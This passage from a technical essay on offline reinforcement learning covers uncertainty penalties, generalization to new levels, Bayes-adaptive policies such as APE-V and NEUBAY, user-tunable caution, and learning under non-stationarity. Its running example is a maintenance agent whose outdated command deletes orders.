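A developer could make the update visible by adding the software version to the state. The 10,000 successes would then apply only to the old version, so they would no longer lead the agent to trust the command. But if the agent treats the versions as unrelated, the update puts it in a new state where it has no data on any other action either, including checking the documentation.

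The penalty can't rank actions that were never tried. Each could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so every lower bound is 0. In MOReL's planning model, every such action leads to the halt state and has the same value.

An ensemble produces a ranking, but the penalty can make it less reliable. Suppose five networks each estimate the values of two unfamiliar actions, one of which is better by 1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Comparing the average estimates picks the better action 79 percent of the time. Subtracting 1.5 times the observed spread from each average lowers this to about 70 percent, because the two actions are equally uncertain and their observed spreads differ only by chance.

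Pessimism doesn't supply a safe default either, because doing nothing is also an action, and the log has no data on how it turns out in the new state. If the update arrives while the agent is moving the order database to another server, stopping could leave half the orders on each server. A designer has to use knowledge from outside the log to specify a fallback for such situations, or arrange for a person to take over.

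Real situations are rarely this new. Most new states share features with old ones, and a network may generalize from them correctly.

### New levels and new instructions

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested whether offline methods generalize to new situations better than imitation does. It used Procgen, 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. The training data for each game were a million steps of a trained agent playing 200 levels. Behavior cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer-based methods learned from these data and then played new levels, where the layout and dynamics could differ but the goal stayed the same.

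Cloning scored higher on the new levels than BCQ, CQL and IQL in 12 of the 16 games, although a few of these leads were within the noise. The table shows scores on training levels and then on new ones for six games, averaged over five seeds:

| Game | Cloning | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
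| CoinRun | 9.5 → 8.3 | 8.6 → 7.2 | 8.5 → 7.7 |
| BossFight | 7.2 → 5.9 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| StarPilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

Expert data favor behavioral cloning, so Mediratta and colleagues also mixed in data from a policy half as good as the expert. Cloning still did best overall on new levels. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning on most games, which is the usual result.

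Mediratta and colleagues believe that the offline methods do worse because they avoid actions they didn't encounter in training, while cloning picks the action that fits the most similar training state. They did not test this explanation, and some of their results count against it. Cloning also led in 12 of the 16 games on the *training* levels, so much of its advantage existed before the levels changed. On the mixed data, the average drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all methods. When they tuned CQL's α partly on unseen levels, they chose 4 from 0.5, 1, 4 and 8. If excessive pessimism were the whole problem, a milder setting should have done better. The offline methods seem to have a different weakness, which is trouble learning from many levels at once.

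The second test used WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products, where an agent must buy an item that matches a written description. New descriptions change the goal but not how the store works. After training on human demonstrations, cloning earned a higher average score than BCQ and CQL on both the training descriptions and new ones. BCQ bought exactly the right item slightly more often on the training descriptions, but cloning did so most often on new ones. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that BCQ buys only when it is confident, whereas cloning also earns partial credit for items that nearly match.

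Adding variety to the data helped far more than adding quantity. With the data fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 clearly improved every method's scores on new levels. Collecting ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels improved those scores only slightly. That extra data would have shrunk an uncertainty margin based on row counts to about a third of its size, which the small gain on new levels would not justify.

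An agent that learned by playing did better on average on new levels than any offline method, but it had practiced for 25 million steps. Later offline work has improved on these methods. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents on imagined episodes from a learned world model and reports better scores than leading offline algorithms on unseen levels of seven Procgen games, over three seeds.

### Which differences the penalty creates

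The amount of pessimism may matter less than where the learner applies it. Suppose two identical houses have identical boilers, and the family in the first often used setting 6 while the family in the second hardly ever did. A pessimistic learner then gives setting 6 a lower value in the second house, although it works equally well in both. A network trained on these values learns a difference that doesn't exist, and may extend it to a third identical house.

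In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer study this effect with a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits on a circle and whose task is to reach the center. Training covers four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and the test covers all positions. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so an ideal value function would ignore the rotation.

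To isolate the effect of pessimism, they trained networks to copy value functions that they had made too low on purpose. In the symmetric version, the values were too low in the same way at all four positions. In the asymmetric version, they differed between positions. The table gives test scores averaged over 50 seeds, on a scale where the best possible score is about 1:

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
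|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

At an underestimate of 1, both networks performed perfectly at the training positions, so the difference appeared only in the test. At an underestimate of 10, the asymmetric network also failed at the training positions. Increasing the symmetric pessimism, however, helped, perhaps because it separated bad actions more clearly from good ones.

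Two theorems support this pattern for infinitely wide networks. The first is that if the pessimistic values are symmetric and the best action stands out clearly enough from the others, the policy is optimal at the test positions with high probability, however low the values are. The second is that in some problems, a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric value function is certain to generalize worse than an extremely pessimistic symmetric one.

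In real offline learning, the gaps in the log determine where the penalty falls, so developers have to add the symmetry themselves. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on data from a single position and compared two ways to do this. One adds rotated copies of the observations to the training data. The other penalizes the policy for responding differently to an observation and its rotated copy, whether or not the response is right. With data from a poor policy, the test score was 0.32 with neither method, 0.61 with rotated copies and 0.85 with the consistency penalty. With expert data, the scores were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98.

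The evidence comes from one small task, and the method requires a developer who already knows which differences are irrelevant. The test positions also come from the same distribution as the training positions, so none of these experiments tests a change in the world. After such a change, the technique could do harm. A developer who assumed that the software version makes no difference could train the maintenance agent to respond identically to all versions. The agent would then be just as confident in the cleanup command on the version where that command deletes orders.

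## Policies that go on learning after deployment

After the maintenance agent runs the outdated command and the orders disappear, a fixed policy will run the same command the next time the folder fills up, because it chooses actions based only on the current state. Some researchers therefore train policies whose choices also depend on what has happened since deployment.

### Many worlds that fit one record

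*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its type. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps trying until it is right. A standard Q-learning network learned the game from a limited set of pictures. When it misjudged a new picture, it gave the same wrong answer at every step, because the picture stayed the same. Two variants with the same training score did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried its candidates in order. With ten types of clothing, the second variant can make at most nine mistakes on a picture.

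Ordinary training doesn't teach this, because the network can learn the right answer for every training picture and needs a second guess only on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here, the agent can't see which world it is in. Many possible worlds fit the training data equally well and differ only in situations the data don't cover. Each episode takes place in one of these worlds, drawn at random according to its probability given the data.

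Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, apply this idea to learning from a fixed dataset D. Their objective is the policy's average return over the possible worlds M:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where J_M(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π in world M. A strict worst-case learner would take the minimum over these worlds instead of the average. After the agent has observed a history h of states, actions and rewards since deployment, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

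$$P(M\,|\,D,h)\;\propto\;P(M\,|\,D)\;P(h\,|\,M)$$

The agent gives more weight to possible worlds in which its latest observations were more likely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state and this updated belief, and that a policy that ignores the history can do arbitrarily worse. The result depends on the prior, the agent's belief before it sees any data. The average return equals the agent's expected return after deployment only if the true world is a random draw from that prior.

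### A ten-step choice

Suppose an agent has ten steps and two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The other option has never been tried. With probability 0.4 it gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise it gives 0 at every step.

| Policy | If the untried option pays 1 | If it pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the known option | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Always the untried option | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
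| Try it once, then keep the better option | 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

No policy that ignores results can average more than 5, even if it mixes the two options at random. The adaptive policy risks 0.5 for a chance to gain 5. A strict worst-case learner would still always choose the known option, because that option's worst result is 5 and the adaptive policy's is 4.5.

If a failed trial also reduces the total reward by c, the adaptive policy averages 6.7 − 0.6c, so trying the untried option is worthwhile only while c is below about 2.8. If a failure ends the run, trying averages 4.0, and the agent should avoid the untried option. The value of learning by trial therefore depends mostly on whether the agent can recover from a failure.

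However, an agent that maximizes the Bayesian objective can take large risks. Suppose that only some failures end the run and the rest waste a step. Trying still raises the average reward as long as fewer than 63 percent of failures are final, so the agent would try even when the chance of ruin is almost 38 percent. The objective includes only the reward that ruin would forfeit in the remaining steps. If ruin means a deleted order database, the designers have to include that loss in the reward.

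The result changes again if the agent can test the untried option safely. Suppose a preview takes one step, earns nothing, and reveals whether the option works. The agent then averages 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, even if a real failure would end the run. The "dry run" that a pessimistic maintenance agent avoids is such a preview, and asking a mentor can serve the same purpose. A Bayes-adaptive agent, which follows the best policy under this objective, would give up a step to get that information, provided its prior includes the fact that a dry run is harmless.

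### Weighing several value functions

Calculating the best adaptive policy exactly is infeasible except in tiny problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with APE-V (adaptive policies with ensembles of value functions), which trains several Q-networks and treats each as a possible world. All the networks start an episode with equal weight. After each step, the agent compares each network's estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and multiplies that network's weight by exp(−error²). If one of two equally weighted networks is off by 2 and the other by 0.5, their weights become 2 and 98 percent. The policy takes these weights as an additional input and is trained on many different weightings.

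In one test, the agent had to leave a room with four doors, and a photograph indicated which door was unlocked. APE-V often got out even if only one of its networks had recognized the photograph, because it tried another door when the first wouldn't open. A policy that ranked doors by a lower confidence bound did worse, since a single mistaken network could lower the value assigned to the right door.

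The gains on other tasks were smaller. With data from 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31 percent of new mazes, compared with 23 percent for a conservative version of the same method. With 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79 and 75 percent, a difference within the noise. On five D4RL locomotion datasets, APE-V scored between 3 points lower and 4 points higher than SAC-N, which uses the lowest of many value estimates. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave an agent several distinct strategies to choose between.

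The method can only choose among the worlds that its networks represent. If all the networks predict that boiler setting 9 will heat the house, and the house stays cold overnight, their relative weights don't change. Errors that the networks share therefore prevent this kind of adaptation, as well as making an uncertainty penalty too small.

### Long plans in place of penalties

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian approach. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the world and uses them to train a policy with memory, without penalizing unfamiliar actions. Each simulated run uses one randomly chosen model throughout, so the policy can learn to work out which world it is in.

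Without a penalty, NEUBAY relies on long simulated runs to prevent overestimation. If the value target adds up H predicted rewards before it uses an estimate of later value, any error in that estimate is multiplied by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.08 for 256. In the earlier example, where the estimates climbed to 152 although there was no reward, they would settle at about 1.7 with 64-step targets, assuming the model predicts the rewards correctly.

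Model errors also grow over a long run, so NEUBAY stops a run once the models disagree more than they do about any recorded row. It also normalizes the signals inside each model, which limits how far a predicted state can drift in one step. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, at least a quarter of the simulated runs lasted 64 steps or more. Making the stopping rule stricter shortened the runs and lowered the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets:

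| Stop when disagreement exceeds that of | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every recorded row | 80.1 |
| 99.9 percent of rows | 69.6 |
| 99 percent of rows | 45.1 |
| 90 percent of rows | 22.5 |

Surprisingly, trusting the model less makes the method's results worse, because the agent then relies more on inflated value estimates.

On average, NEUBAY scored below the best competing method on all four groups of tasks. For the robot hand and the ant mazes, the comparison covers only methods that learn a model of the world:

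| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

It had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behavior and 5 of 7 with mediocre behavior but moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage. For the half-trained hopping robot, it scored 54, compared with 111 for the best competitor, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score to 106.

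These results don't show that a penalty is harmful in general. On D4RL locomotion, two mild penalties left the average score at 80, while the strongest lowered it to 57. In the four ant mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty reduced the average from 43 to 12 or less. But all these variants used settings that Ni and colleagues had tuned separately for each dataset, in the true environment, using the version without a penalty.

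It is also unclear how much of the method's performance comes from adapting. A version without memory scored 76 on D4RL locomotion, slightly below the full method, and 67 on NeoRL, slightly above it. Removing memory ruined the policy only in the ant mazes. The clearest evidence for adaptation comes from a simpler test, a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays, where the data covered only one machine. An agent with a large penalty never tried the other machine. The Bayesian agent tried it briefly, losing a little when it was worse and gaining a lot when it was better.

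### Training for later improvement

In September 2026, Ni and colleagues generalized this line of research, arguing that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so, even if it performs somewhat worse at first. They name three aims. *Memory* lets past events influence later choices, *exploration* keeps the agent able to try uncertain but promising actions, and *self-correction* lets it abandon a choice that turns out badly. The policy can improve by using the agent's growing history, by planning, or through further training of the network.

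Excessive caution learned offline can be hard to undo after deployment. Suppose offline training leaves a good action with a probability of one in a million. The agent then has only a 0.01 percent chance of taking it at least once in 100 tries, so later learning has almost nothing to reinforce. Raising the probability to 1 percent raises that chance to 63 percent, but if the unfamiliar action is a destructive command, the agent is just as likely to run it at least once in 100 tries. Unlike an agent that keeps its options open by acting randomly, a Bayes-adaptive agent avoids some of this danger because it explores only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss.

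Ni and colleagues answer three objections:

- Some researchers want to keep conservatism first because it prevents overestimation and suits high-stakes uses. Ni and colleagues reply that long-horizon planning can also control overestimation, and that an adaptive policy can still be moderately conservative.
- Others would leave adaptation to later online training. The reply is that this works if trials are plentiful, but that a narrow starting policy wastes them if they are scarce. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often reweights behavior the model already has and seldom discovers new behavior.
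- A third objection is that offline methods already use memory and planning. Ni and colleagues accept this, but point out that such methods usually recombine recorded behavior and don't prepare the agent to explore.

The second reply is the strongest, and CQL's difficulty when it began learning online supports it. Cal-QL, which puts a floor under the value estimates, shows that a conservative method can also be prepared for later learning. The first reply is weaker because it rests on NEUBAY, which lost most clearly on narrow data and overestimated values when its simulated runs were shortened. Ni and colleagues list overestimation as a major open problem. They also acknowledge that tests of adaptability have mostly used slot-machine problems or modified versions of existing tasks. A single episode leaves little time to benefit from exploration, and they call for benchmarks that measure improvement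 over several episodes in the same world.

### Caution that a user can adjust

The amount of caution can also stay open until deployment. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy, LION, that takes the degree of caution as an input λ. In simulated runs, training maximizes the sum over steps of

$$\lambda\,\hat r(s,a)-(1-\lambda)\,\big(a-\hat\pi_b(s)\big)^2$$

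where r̂ is the lowest reward that an ensemble of models predicts and π̂_b(s) is the estimated action of the behavior policy. At λ = 0 the policy imitates, and at λ = 1 it is free to pursue predicted reward. (In MOPO, a larger λ meant more caution, but here it means less.) Training draws λ at random, mostly near 0 or 1, so a single network learns the whole range.

An operator starts at λ = 0, checks that the system behaves as before, and raises λ in small steps. If the results get worse, the operator lowers it again, without retraining. This avoids some large, unexpected drops in performance. On one dataset from a simulated industrial plant, an earlier method that did well elsewhere scored −243, while the policy that had produced the data scored −75.

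At its best λ, LION matched or beat the strongest earlier method on 13 of 16 industrial datasets. This comparison favors LION because the other methods ran with their standard settings. As λ varied, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. This pattern is more useful to an operator, who could find a good setting by adjusting λ in small steps. By contrast, MOPO policies trained separately with slightly different penalties could behave very differently.

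*Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) automates the search and compares seven strategies on 19 datasets. The most cautious strategy stops as soon as one result is worse than the previous one. It rarely performed worse than the old policy, but it ended with lower returns than any other strategy. A second strategy stops only after performance drops below the old policy's, then returns to the best setting found. It avoided losses nearly as well and reached almost the highest returns, but did much worse when it had only a few trials.

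Both searches need a quick and reliable measure of success. Suppose a higher λ causes a disaster once in a thousand runs. An operator who watches 20 runs before each increase has a 98 percent chance of seeing no disaster, and will probably raise λ again.

### Evidence that goes out of date

A model does *in-context reinforcement learning* when it improves its decisions without any change to its weights, using the actions and results in its context, the input it reads before each choice. One way to train such a model is to have it imitate another algorithm's full learning histories, from poor early performance to skilled play, so that it learns both to act well and to improve.

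A longer history is usually better evidence if the world stays the same. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that this is no longer true once the world changes. A history full of successful cleanups misleads the maintenance agent after the update but becomes useful again if somebody restores the old software, so the agent has to judge which parts of its history still apply.

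The agent's conclusions depend on which worlds it considers possible. Suppose it assumes that the command has a constant success rate and initially treats all rates as equally likely. After 10,000 successes and one failure, it expects the next use to succeed with a probability of 99.98 percent. A second agent expects one failure in 10,000 uses under the old software, but also allows a 1 percent chance that an update has just made the command fail every time. After the same failure, it is 99 percent sure that the command has changed, whereas a discounted record needed 72 failures. But someone had to tell the second agent that commands can change, because the log contained no such case, and the first failure still destroyed orders.

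Evidence that trained agents can handle such changes is limited. According to Run and Ding, many evaluations measure performance on new tasks or improvement with a longer history, but neither measure shows whether an agent recovers after a change or rejects outdated examples. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent's performance recovers, how much outdated evidence harms that performance, and whether the agent can reuse old experience when an earlier situation returns. Some recent research has begun to study these questions, but the field has no common standard for reporting results.

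### Late feedback and permanent mistakes

Feedback also has to arrive in time. In the ten-step choice, suppose the agent tries the new option once, then uses the known one until it learns the result. Each step of delay lowers the average by 0.2. With a delay of nine steps, the average is 4.9, and trying the new option is no longer worthwhile.

A deployed assistant may do much worse, because it repeats an action many times before it learns the result of the first. If 1 percent of the web shop's 12,000 daily requests are for refunds to a new bank card, and fraud reports take 30 days to arrive, an assistant that grants them all will have paid 3,600 refunds before the first report. Limiting the number of these refunds it can pay before then would reduce the damage but also slow its learning.

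A policy that keeps learning after deployment can't undo some of its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a driver whose records cover mostly main roads and a few trips along shorter side streets. Their adaptive driver tries a side street and turns back if it is blocked, which works only if the driver can turn around. For safety-critical uses, the NEUBAY paper recommends restoring uncertainty penalties. But a penalty doesn't distinguish a mistake that wastes a minute from one that is permanent, and a log without failures contains no evidence about which mistakes are permanent. The maintenance agent can learn from a deleted folder only if a backup exists, and it needs to know whether one does before it runs the command.
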